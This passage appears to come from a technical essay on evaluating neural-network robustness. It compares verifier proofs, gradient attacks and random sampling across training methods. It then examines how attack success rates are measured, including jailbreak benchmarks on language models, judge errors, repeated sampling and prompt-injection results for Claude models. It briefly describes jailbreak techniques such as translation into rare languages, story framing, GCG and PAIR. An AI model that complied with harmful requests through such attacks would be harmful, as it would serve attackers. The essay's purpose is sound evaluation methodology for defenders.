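| QLL ($p=5$) | 95.9% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

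The other three fuzzy logics gave nearly the same results as Gödel logic.

On the Gödel networks, the attack with Gödel's loss found violations for 5.3% of the images. Random draws violated the property 4.7% of the time, and the networks misclassified 2.5% of the images before any perturbation. The attack did hardly better than random sampling, presumably because it stayed wherever it started, like PGD at the centre of the tent. With QLL's loss, the same search found violations for 99.7% of the images. Marabou's results were similar: it proved the property for none of the images and left only 0.4% undecided. The attack with Gödel's loss therefore failed on 94.7% of the images almost entirely because of the loss, not because the networks were robust.

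A flat loss also hinders training, because if the search finds no violation, there is nothing to correct. The Gödel networks ended up about as fragile as those trained on labels alone.

The gap between CAcc and CSec has a different cause for the QLL networks. They misclassified 3.9% of the clean images, and random noise raised the error rate to only 4.1%, but the attack found violations for about 32% of the images. Random draws hardly ever hit these violations, so finding them takes a search, as in the linear example with 784 inputs.

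The further drop from 67.8% to 46.0% may be due entirely to the time limit. CSat is between 46% and 76%, depending on how many of the undecided balls contain violations. CSat can't exceed CSec on the same images, so the attack result lowers the upper limit to about 68%. Marabou found violations in only 24% of the balls, which suggests that some of the undecided ones contain violations that APGD would find in seconds. The comparison is approximate because the attack covered the whole test set, while CSat was measured on a sample of 100 images and could be off by several points.

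The STL networks' score falls from 68.5% to 8.2% when the attack switches to QLL's loss. The flat region doesn't explain this drop, because STL's loss keeps changing after the condition is met. Flinkow and colleagues show that for a formula with "and", the gradient of STL's loss can point in a very different direction from the gradient of the worst term. That would send an attack the wrong way, though they say they can't fully separate this effect from others.

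### A flat loss on its own

SCR gives a cleaner test because it contains no "and". It requires only that the true class score at least $\eta$. DL2's loss is $\max(\eta-z_y,0)$, while QLL and STL both use $\eta-z_y$. The losses are identical while the condition fails. Once it holds, DL2's loss stays at zero, while the other two keep falling as $z_y$ rises.

On MNIST with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the networks trained with DL2 had a CSec of 100.0% under the DL2 loss, but 62.7% when the loss had no cut-off at zero. Removing the cut-off also had a large effect on training. Marabou proved the property for 24.2% of the images on the DL2 networks and 93.4% on the QLL networks. On Fashion-MNIST the figures were 15.2% and 99.0%. CAcc was 100.0% for all of these networks, so random sampling could not have detected these differences.

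The results are even odder on a set of 340 photographs of dice, each showing three faces. One property requires that the network never report two opposite faces at once when each colour value changes by at most 4/255. The networks trained with Gödel logic and with Łukasiewicz logic, another fuzzy logic, have the same accuracy, CSat, standard deviations and shares of undecided cases as the networks trained on labels alone.

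Unless the table contains a copying error, the constraint loss had a gradient of zero throughout training, and all three methods produced the same networks. Yet the CSec of these networks was 95.0% under Gödel's loss, 97.4% under Łukasiewicz's and 55.3% under QLL's. Marabou proved the property for 12.4% of the images and left 5.6% undecided, so even 55.3% is at least 37 points too high. A reader who compared the published own-loss scores would wrongly conclude that one kind of training was slightly better than the other.

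### Whether the common attack is fair

Flinkow and colleagues introduced the attack with QLL's loss to test every network in the same way. They describe it as a more uniform setting, not a definitive measure. The obvious worry is that QLL is the method they propose.

This matters less than it might seem for CR, because the loss is a rescaled cross-entropy, which most attackers would try anyway. The loss does share the weakness that Croce and Hein found in cross-entropy on very confident networks. QLL's gradient never vanishes in exact arithmetic, but with $p=5$, a lead of 22 over every rival makes it round to zero in 32-bit numbers.

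The choice of attack loss may favour the QLL networks, because only they were trained against it. Bastani and colleagues' retrained network had the same advantage. But QLL's lead doesn't come from the choice of attack, because on MNIST it also leads on CSat, which doesn't depend on any attack loss. Marabou proved CR for 46.0% of the images on the QLL networks, while the average on the DL2 networks would be only 36.8% even if every undecided ball were free of violations.

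However, QLL's loss isn't always the strongest. On the dice, Flinkow and colleagues attacked five sets of STL-trained networks with both losses, and STL's loss found slightly more violations every time. For a property that requires exactly one face from each opposite pair, for example, CSec was 41.8% with STL's loss and 44.7% with QLL's. These differences are much smaller than the spread between seeds. Still, an evaluator could easily run both attacks on every image and count an image as secure only if both fail.

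Even the lower of the two results may be far too high. For the same property, the QLL networks had a CSec of 49.7% under the common attack and a CSat of at most 20.6%. Both percentages are consistent with using all 68 test images, so sampling doesn't explain the gap. The attack, with 30 steps and three restarts, missed a violation on at least 29% of the images.

### Clothing, footwear and half the radius

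The rule that forbids confusing clothing with footwear is weaker than CR, and more networks come close to satisfying it. The next table gives scores on Fashion-MNIST. The networks were trained for this rule at $\varepsilon=0.1$, and Marabou also checked them at half that radius. Each CSat range runs from the share proved to the share either proved or undecided.

| Trained with | CAcc | CSec, own loss | CSec, QLL loss | CSat, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | CSat, $\varepsilon=0.05$ |
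|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 99.9% | – | 35.8% | 19.0–20.8% | 54.0–66.4% |
| DL2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 61.8% | 31.0–67.6% | 85.6–94.4% |
| STL | 99.9% | 99.8% | 56.2% | 25.8–60.8% | 79.2–93.8% |
| QLL ($p=5$) | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 87.2–99.2% | 99.8% |
| QLL ($p=1$) | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 97.4–99.4% | 99.6–99.8% |

CAcc doesn't distinguish any of these networks from the others. For those trained on labels alone, about 80% of the balls contain violations, but a random draw from such a ball finds one only about once in 800 tries. That rate may be good enough for a shop sorting photographs of its stock, but someone trying to get a boot listed as a coat would have little trouble.

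DL2 and STL are slightly ahead of QLL on own-loss CSec, while QLL is far ahead on CSat. The common attack gives the same order as the verifier, but on the networks trained on labels alone it missed violations near roughly 15% of the images.

Halving the radius makes the differences smaller. The share proved is 56 points higher for QLL with $p=5$ than for DL2 on the larger balls, but only 14 points higher on the smaller ones. Someone who cares only about changes of up to 0.05 might reasonably choose DL2, which also kept slightly higher ordinary accuracy (86.9% against 85.2%).

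For CR on MNIST, halving the radius raises the share proved from 46.0% to 88.2% for QLL and from 10.4% to 38.6% for DL2, but the share stays at 0.0% for the Gödel networks, and their undecided share rises from 0.4% to 15.8%. At the full radius, nearly every ball for these networks contains a violation that Marabou can find quickly. At half the radius, violations are probably rarer or absent, so Marabou has to attempt a proof and often runs out of time. On the QLL networks, the undecided share falls from 30.0% to 0.8% because most of the proofs become easy.

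### A second MNIST experiment

In the 2025 paper, Flinkow and colleagues trained networks for SR on MNIST, with $\varepsilon=0.3$ and a limit of 0.05 on how far any output may move. They did not run a verifier on these networks.

| Score | Trained on labels only | Trained with DL2 | Trained with fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 99.30% | 96.96% | 86.27% |
| CAcc | 85.64% | 98.08% | 99.15% |
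| CSec | 0.49% | 92.38% | 92.18% |

The networks trained for SR scored higher on both CAcc and CSec than the network trained on labels alone. The fuzzy-logic network has a higher CAcc than the DL2 network, but their CSec differs by only 20 images out of 10,000. The fuzzy-logic network also misclassified almost 14% of the clean images. SR doesn't require a correct answer, so choosing by CAcc alone would mean choosing the worse classifier.

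The two scores of 92% are also less reliable than they appear in the table. DL2's loss for this property is $\max(\|f(x)-f(\hat{x})\|-\delta,0)$, which is flat wherever SR holds. Thirty restarts give the attack more chances to begin at a violation, but the 2026 results show how misleading a flat loss can be. The paper also reports whichever of the last ten training epochs has the highest product of the three test scores, which makes the published scores somewhat too high even if the attack is strong.

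### A drone controller

The other experiment in the 2025 paper uses the gliding drone that should follow the line $y=-x$. Its shape imitates the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. A network with six inputs, which include the drone's velocities, pitch and position, steers it by shifting its centre of mass. An output of at least 0.187 makes it pitch down, and a lower output makes it pitch up. Flinkow and colleagues tested four properties:

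| Property | Labels only: CAcc | Labels only: CSec | DL2: CAcc | DL2: CSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: pitch down | 96.88% | 34.38% | 100% | 98.44% |
| Near the line at a moderate pitch: intermediate output | 23.44% | 0% | 100% | 95.31% |
| Just above the line, diving fast: pitch up | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95.31% |
| Lipschitz robustness with $L=0.3$ | 57.81% | 0% | 100% | 71.88% |

("Labels" here are the outputs of a conventional controller that the network learned to copy.)

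Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/64; for example, 96.88% is 62 out of 64 and 34.38% is 22 out of 64. This suggests 64 test points, which is plausible for such a small dataset. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes the same drone and reports 24 readings from each of nine simulations, or 216 in total. The scores could instead come from a single batch, since the example command for the accompanying software, *property-driven-ml*, processes 64 inputs at a time.

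The scores are imprecise. A result of 22 out of 64 is compatible with a true share of about 24% to 47%. A CAcc of 100% only shows, with 95% confidence, that the average violation rate is below about 4.6%. The real uncertainty is larger, because successive readings from one flight resemble each other. On the third property, CSec was 95.31% for DL2 and 92.19% for fuzzy logic, a difference of two test points out of 64, which is too small to be meaningful. On Lipschitz robustness, fuzzy logic reached 93.75%, or 60 out of 64, compared with 46 for DL2, a difference that is harder to attribute to the choice of test points.

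On the first property, random draws found few violations and an attack found many, which is the familiar case. On the third, all 64 random draws were violations for the network trained on labels alone. Random sampling is enough to reject a controller like that, and it takes less computation than an attack or a verifier. Kessler and colleagues explain that the data contain no examples of the behaviour this property requires, so the network could not learn it.

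This result is puzzling because Kessler and colleagues verified what looks like the same property for every network they tested, including an ordinary one. Their networks were smaller, with 11 hidden neurons instead of 96, and the regions may also differ. The 2025 framework paper defines "moving fast" as an x-velocity of at most −0.3 metres per second, but the permitted range for that input is 0.97 to 3.49, so no valid input qualifies. Kessler and colleagues put the limit on the y-velocity, which makes sense, so "x-velocity" is probably a misprint. If the code contains the same mistake, the 0% applies to inputs that the drone would never produce.

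For the first property, Kessler and colleagues looked for the smallest height above the line from which Marabou could prove that the network always pitches down. It was 46 metres for the ordinary network, 30 for DL2 and 27 for Gödel logic, although the last two were trained for 2 metres. They call these guarantees too weak to be useful.

The ordinary network's 46-metre result for a drone above the line may cover no valid inputs. Under the input ranges in the framework paper, the drone can be at most $41.71+4.20=45.91$ metres above the line, and any network satisfies a property about an empty region. The result for a drone below the line has the same problem, since it is 42 metres for all the networks and the greatest possible depth is 41.20 metres. If both studies used the same ranges, these verifications establish nothing about the controllers.

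### Which rankings survive a change of score

For CR on MNIST, QLL comes last among the logics under own-loss CSec but first under CAcc, CSat and the common attack. Own-loss CSec shouldn't be used to rank training methods, because each method faces a different attack and methods with the least useful gradients face the weakest attacks.

QLL's lead over the other logics is solid for CR on MNIST and for the clothing and footwear rule, where it holds under the common attack and for proofs at both radii. On SCR, QLL ties with STL because the two losses are the same. On the dice rule about opposite faces, the best QLL setting has a CSat of 82.9% (standard deviation 7.2 points) and the best STL setting 82.4% (standard deviation 18.9 points). Flinkow and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that QLL consistently does better than any other logic in their experiments.

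The ranking of the remaining methods varies by task. On MNIST, DL2 has a higher CSat than STL for CR but a much lower one for SCR. Its CSat on that dice rule, 13.5%, is also far below STL's. Whether training for a property beats training on labels alone depends on the score. For CR on Fashion-MNIST, DL2 raised CSec under the common attack from 0.1% to 7.8% but lowered CAcc from 82.0% to 74.3%. An ordinary user might well be better off with the network trained on labels alone.

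Differences between training runs can also change a ranking. For CR on MNIST, DL2's mean CSat over five networks is 10.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.6 points. Scores can't be negative, so a spread that large is only possible if one network scored about 49% and the other four averaged around 1%. That one network scored higher than the QLL average of 46.0%, so a study with a single seed could have found the two methods about equal.

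## What an attack success rate measures

Many robustness tests report an attack success rate (ASR) instead of CSat, CSec or CAcc. Casadio and colleagues write that the literature usually refers to CAcc as "1 - success rate". If so, a success rate of 6% would mean that 6% of random inputs violate the property. Most published success rates measure something else, and a single test can produce several different rates.

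### Searches and random draws

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) define the success rate of an untargeted attack as the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassifies after the attack. Any wrong answer counts as a success. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023) uses the same definition. One minus this rate is CSec for CR, computed on the images that the network originally classified correctly. The 15 attacks that Dong, Fu and colleagues tested all search for a violation instead of sampling inputs at random.

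One minus the success rate equals CAcc only if the "attack" is one uniform random draw from each ball. On the MNIST networks that Flinkow and colleagues trained on labels alone, for example, CAcc was 94.0% and CSec under the common attack was 0.0%. The attack success rate on these networks would be 6% by Casadio and colleagues' wording but is 100% by the usual definition.

### The inputs in the denominator

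Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack then changes its answer on 270 of the 900. The remaining 630 images are still correct, so robust accuracy is 63%. In general, with ordinary accuracy $a$ and a success rate $s$ on the correctly classified images,

$$\text{robust accuracy}=a(1-s)$$

which here is $0.9\times0.7=0.63$. The same run gives three possible success rates:

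| What counts as a success | Out of | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The attack made a correct answer wrong (270) | 900 correct images | 30% |
| The attack made a correct answer wrong (270) | all 1,000 images | 27% |
| The answer is wrong after the attack (370) | all 1,000 images | 37% |

Dong and colleagues use the first. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) does too, and attacks only the images that were correct at the start, which makes the product above exact. (If the attack also runs on misclassified images, it may accidentally correct a few.)

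*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula of the third kind. The paper presents a system for attacking networks that classify records such as bank customers or web pages. One of the paper's networks detects phishing pages with 94.7% accuracy. Under the formula, an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of 5.3% on that network's full test set.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all images and describes the result as carrying the same information as robust accuracy. This holds for the 37%, which is 1 minus the robust accuracy of 63%. Calculating robust accuracy from the 27% also requires the ordinary accuracy. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that the success rate equals 1 minus robust accuracy when a network has 100% ordinary accuracy. All three rates are then equal.

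*RobustBlack* prefers the success rate because robust accuracy depends on how accurate a network was before the attack. But leaving out that earlier accuracy can reverse a ranking. A second network with $a=0.7$ and $s=0.2$ has the lower success rate, yet its robust accuracy is only 56%. The useless network that labels every input a coat has a success rate of 0%. The two rates are also measured on different images, since each covers only the images its own network classifies correctly, and for the less accurate network these may be only the easy ones. Comparing both networks on the images that both classify correctly would avoid this.

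A targeted attack succeeds only if the network outputs one particular wrong class. Dong and colleagues calculate its success rate by dividing the number of successes by the number of all images. If the attacker wants an image of a cat to be classified as a truck and the network classifies it as a dog, the attack has failed, although CR is violated. One minus a targeted success rate can therefore be far above robust accuracy.

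An attack success rate is informative only if the perturbation is limited. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that an unbounded attack should always reach 100%, if necessary by replacing the image with one from another class. For unbounded attacks, it recommends reporting the size of the perturbation instead.

### Several attempts per input

Let an attacker make $k$ independent tries at each input and count the input as a success if any try works. If one try at $\hat{x}$ succeeds with probability $p(\hat{x})$, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p(\hat{x}))^k$. The expected success rate is

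$$\mathrm{ASR}(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{\hat{x}\in\mathcal{X}}\left(1-(1-p(\hat{x}))^k\right)$$

When each try is a uniform draw from the ball, this formula connects all three scores. With $k=1$ it gives the average violation rate, which is 1 minus the expected CAcc. With a larger $k$ it gives 1 minus the expected CSec for an attack that tests $k$ random points. As $k$ goes to infinity, every input with a positive violation rate counts as a success. If the network is continuous and a violation requires a strictly negative margin, the limit is therefore 1 minus CSat.

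A blind search needs about $0.69/p$ tries for an even chance of success at one input, or 69 tries if $p$ is 1%. A gradient attack may need far fewer, as it did on the linear classifier with 784 inputs.

The average rate at one try doesn't determine what happens later. If 1% of inputs always fail and the rest never do, 100 tries still give 1%. If every input fails 1% of the time, they give 63%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) covers cases in between by assuming that the rates follow a Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The share of inputs that resist all $k$ tries is then

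$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. All four rows below have a success rate of 1% at one try:

| How the rates vary between inputs | 1 try | 100 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs always fail, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Beta, $\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=9.9$ | 1% | 22% | 50% |
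| Beta, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=99$ | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| Every input fails 1% of the time | 1% | 63% | 100% |

For large $k$, the resisting share shrinks in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$. Ten times as many tries reduce it tenfold when $\alpha=1$, but only by about a fifth when $\alpha=0.1$. A small $\alpha$ means that many inputs have rates very close to zero. A Beta distribution gives every input a positive rate, so the success rate approaches 100% as $k$ grows. This model can't show whether some inputs have no violation, because it assumes that every input has one.

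Putting the average single-try success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives the last row of the table, which is the highest success rate over $k$ tries possible for that average. Extrapolating from a single-try result this way therefore overstates the success rate unless all inputs are equally vulnerable.

Repeated tries matter especially for language models, the networks behind chatbots, because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. A jailbreak gets such a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open model, without disguising them. With one answer per request, they counted no successes. With 100 answers per request, at their software's default randomness, they counted successes on 50% of the requests. These results are compatible, because no success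 in 50 single tries shows only that the average success rate per try is probably below about 6%.

The spread of success rates across prompts can also change while the average stays the same. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 2 chat models on 100 harmful prompts under 49 settings for how the model picks its next word. The single-try success rate stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with randomness, because more prompts moved from a success rate of practically zero to a slightly higher one.

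### Errors in judging success

For an image classifier, checking for success only takes a comparison of two labels. For a language model, someone has to decide whether an answer really complies with the request, and this someone is usually a program, which researchers call the judge. If $\alpha$ now stands for the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate at one try is

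$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true successes that it labels as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it labels as successes. Suppose the true success rate is 1%, and the judge has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 2%. The measured success rate is then $0.01+0.02\times0.99=2.98\%$, and about two thirds of the reported successes are false.

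If both error rates are known, solving for $\alpha$ gives the corrected rate $(\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR})/(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})$. This correction works poorly when successes are rare. In the example, if the false-alarm rate is only known to be between 1% and 3%, the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 2%.

Extra tries give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 tries each, even if no answer complied. The calculation assumes the mistakes are independent. A judge that repeatedly makes mistakes on the same few requests would inflate the rate less.

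The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight jailbreaks on three models and scored the answers with three judges. One jailbreak translates the request into a less common language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% according to a keyword check, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 62.7% according to a classifier trained on human preferences, and 2.7% according to a language model with detailed scoring instructions. They read 50 of the final answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025) also found that rule-based matching noticeably inflated success rates, because small models sometimes gave answers unrelated to the prompt.

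None of these judges is the strictest on every attack. DeepInception, a jailbreak that hides the request in a science-fiction story, scored 0% with the classifier but 37.3% with the language model that had scored the translations so low. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for the answers, so they could not measure either judge's error rate.

### Inputs that must be possible

Changing the numbers in a record may produce one that can't exist, whereas a picture with slightly altered pixels is still a picture. For example, Ben-Tov and colleagues attack a phishing detector whose input is ten numbers computed from a web page, and no page can have 100% of its links empty and 20% leading to other sites. They therefore also report a feasible success rate, which counts only the altered records that both fool the network and obey a set of rules learned from real data.

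With one set of rules, their own attack had a feasible success rate of 87.6% on the phishing data. Ordinary PGD had 67.1% with access to the rules and 3.3% without it. We can infer little about the network's robustness from the low figure, since nearly all of PGD's altered records broke the rules. If infeasible inputs don't count, the attack should search only among feasible ones. One minus the feasible success rate is then CSec for a smaller region.

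The 87.6% may be too high because the rules are imperfect. On bank records, rules learned by the same algorithm accepted 99.1% of genuine records but rejected only 7.9% of the records that Ben-Tov and colleagues had constructed to be impossible. If the rules for phishing pages are equally weak, many of the "feasible" records may not correspond to any page.

They checked this more directly on 11 real phishing pages that the network had detected. They edited the pages by hand, using the altered records as instructions, and got up to six (about 55%) past the detector without changing how the pages looked. Six out of 11 is compatible with a true share from 23% to 83%, but these six attacks did produce working pages.

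A deployed system may also have a detector that blocks suspicious inputs. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* multiplies the success rate by the share of altered pictures that the detector misses. An attack with a 90% success rate would count as 9% successful if the detector missed one altered picture in ten. This calculation assumes that the attacker does not also try to fool the detector.

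### Comparing rates from different studies

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that differences between published success rates often do not show that one model is safer or one attack better. They treat each success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. Comparing two rates is justified if the probabilities are meaningful to compare and the rates measure them accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one would fail the first condition, however large the trial.

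They find much the same mistake in a well-known comparison of two attacks on Llama 2. Generation Exploitation, which varies the model's settings, had a success rate of 89%. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of characters to append to the prompt, had a success rate of 31%. But the 89% came from generating 392 answers per prompt and having a scoring program pick the most promising one, while the 31% came from a single answer per prompt. A prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. A fairer test of GCG would have used 392 of the 500 strings it produces during its search.

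Some comparisons are still useful when attacks get unequal numbers of tries. For independent tries, the expected success rate can't fall as $k$ grows, so if GCG had scored higher with its single answer, its lead would have been convincing. The comparison fails here because the attack with more tries scored higher.

Repeating a prompt unchanged can be a strong attack. In a study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaks succeeded on 88% of the prompts for one Llama 2 model, with about 50 tries per prompt, compared with a baseline of 31% from asking once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 prompts unchanged, 50 times each with highly random sampling, and got 83%. They used a slightly different judge, so the five-point difference may not be meaningful. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that any new jailbreak that uses several tries should have to outperform repeating the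 prompt the same number of times.

Some of these 160 prompts aren't harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts in the "political activities" category with OpenAI's policy and judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, arguably for seven, and not for the other two. A high success rate on such prompts doesn't show that a model is unsafe. This criticism also applies to their own 83%, although it affects the jailbreaks and the baseline alike.

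Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates may not be comparable even when everyone uses the same prompts and the same judge, as in the benchmarks HarmBench and JailbreakBench, because a judge can make different mistakes on different models. In their example, an attack has a true success rate of 50% on each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of the successes on the first model and counts 16% of the failures as successes, while the figures for the second model are 90% and 30%. In tests of another jailbreak, its developers noticed that their judges often mistook one model's safe answers for harmful ones.

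An attack's success rate also depends on its settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites prompts for another. PAIR comes with three sets of instructions for the rewriting model. After three rounds of rewriting, these succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of 100 prompts, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. A paper could report either 69% or 88% as PAIR's success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues note that different papers use "Top-1" both for the success rate of the best single version and for the rate of success by any version.

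Maple and colleagues conclude that the three sets of instructions work on different prompts, but their figures don't establish this. Three independent attacks with success rates of 53%, 55% and 69% would together succeed on $1-0.47\times0.45\times0.31=93\%$ of prompts, more than the 88% they observed. After one round, the same calculation gives 49%, and they observed 48%. The gain may therefore come largely from having three tries instead of one. Running the best instructions three times would be a useful check. It still seems right to report, as they advise, the result for each setting, the average over all settings, and the share of prompts on which any setting succeeds.

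Nguyen and colleagues followed up on Chouldechova and colleagues' concerns and showed that the ranking of two attacks can reverse. On one model, an attack that rewrites the request had a 64% success rate with up to 25 answers per request, while DeepInception had a 32% success rate with one. When each could have at most five answers, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. The second test also reduced the rewriting attack's separate searches from five to one, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

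Chouldechova and colleagues exempt attacks meant only to find examples of bad behaviour. A single genuine success proves that a violation exists, whatever the denominator of the success rate.

### What to report with a success rate

For an image classifier, a sentence or two can contain nearly everything a reader needs: "The network classified 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. PGD with 100 steps and five random starts, limited to an L∞ distance of 8/255, changed the answer on 270 of those 900." From these counts, a reader can calculate robust accuracy and all three versions of the success rate. If the inputs are records, the report should also give the feasibility rules and how often those rules are wrong.

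An attack success rate for a language model needs a longer description. Nguyen and colleagues ask for the exact definition of success, the number of answers per request, the rule for stopping or choosing among them, and the settings of both the model and the attack. The description should also count calls to other models, because an attack limited to five answers may use many more calls to rewrite its prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues also ask for the judge's error rates, reported separately for each model and each attack. The baseline is the success rate of the unchanged request with the same number of tries.

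The most useful addition to a reported attack success rate is a record, for each input, of how many tries the attacker made and which succeeded. If the tries are independent, other researchers can then estimate the average success rate for one try, or for any other number of tries up to the number made. If the model's answers are also available, researchers can rescore them later with a better judge.

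## The same three questions for language models

The property people most want from a language model has the form "never produce this kind of output", such as instructions for making a weapon or a false claim to have looked something up. We can still ask whether a violation exists, how hard it is to find and how often users meet one. But CSat, CSec and CAcc rely on a ball of nearby inputs, a fixed output for each input and a condition that a program can check exactly, and language models usually have none of these.

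### Prompts, answers and judges

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. No distance between strings of tokens tracks meaning well, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewording may preserve it. Researchers replace the ball with a list of prompts, a set of rewordings or a probability distribution over prompts, and have not agreed on a standard.

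Rewording a request can greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) took 309 harmful requests and used another model to produce 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each. For one request, the estimated probability that the open model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of the 25 rewordings.

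The model also draws its answer at random, one token at a time, so a single prompt $x$ has its own violation rate:

$$p(x)=\Pr_{y\sim M(x)}\left[h(x,y)=1\right]$$

Here $y$ is an answer drawn from the model $M$, and $h$ is the judge, usually another language model, which returns 1 if it classifies the answer as a violation. For an image classifier, the number corresponding to $p(x)$ for a single picture is always 0 or 1. The violation rate that users experience is the average of $p(x)$ over the prompts they send.

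The existence question is almost trivial when a language model samples its answers at random. The softmax function gives every possible next token a positive probability, so every finite answer, including a harmful one, has a positive probability. In exact arithmetic, $p(x)$ is therefore above zero for every prompt to which some answer would be a violation, and a CSat-like score is 0% for any such model. Software that discards unlikely tokens, or a filter on the outputs, can change this. A more useful question is whether any prompt has a violation rate above some tolerance $\tau$, or whether a violation exists at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable token. Temperature 1 means drawing from the model's own probabilities.

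### What a verifier can prove about text

Proofs exist for small text classifiers, and α,β-CROWN decided every instance of the safeNLP benchmark. But these networks take 30 numbers as input, so another program must first convert each sentence into numbers, and the proof doesn't cover that step. The proof covers a box in the 30-dimensional input space. Some rewordings of a sentence may fall outside the box, and a violating point inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

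There is no comparable proof for a large generative model. α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the instances undecided for small image transformers, and large language models are transformers with billions of parameters. They also run once for every token they write, and each token becomes part of the next input, so a proof about a 500-token answer would have to follow 500 runs. Checking every prompt is infeasible too, because even with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which is small by current standards, there are about $10^{159}$ prompts of 34 tokens.

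A proof also needs a formal condition. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a judge model can supply one. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could be defined as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code contains a bug. A verifier would then have to analyze both models together, and its proof would be about GPT-4's verdicts, which are not always right.

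They also give an example in which estimating frequency is much easier than showing existence. Suppose a model outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, which is a scrambled 256-bit number. Finding an input that produces one particular hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate at about $2^{-256}$, because the outputs behave like random numbers.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

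Even without a proof, sampling can show that violations exist. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, unchanged, to five open models and compared one answer at temperature 0 with 10,000 answers at temperature 1. A model trained to judge harmfulness scored the answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

| Model | Harmful single answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
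|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If the judge's false alarms were independent, a false-alarm rate of two in 100,000 would be enough to produce Olmo's 17.9% even if every answer were harmless. The larger figures are harder to explain by false alarms alone. The rise for Llama-3.1-8B suggests that many requests have violation rates well below 1% but above one in 10,000.

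### Success after 1, 10 or 100 attempts

Developers now publish some attack results by number of attempts, mostly for prompt injection. In this attack, someone plants text in a web page or document to make an AI agent that reads it act against its instructions. The figures below come from tests of Claude models, which Anthropic develops:

| Model and test | Year | 1 attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
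| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 2025 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | 2026 | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 2026 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan IPI benchmark | 2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan IPI benchmark | 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

The Opus 4.5 figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every test case were equally vulnerable, a 4.7% success rate at one attempt would grow to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rate is fairly close to this after ten attempts but far below it after a hundred, so some cases must be much harder to attack than others.

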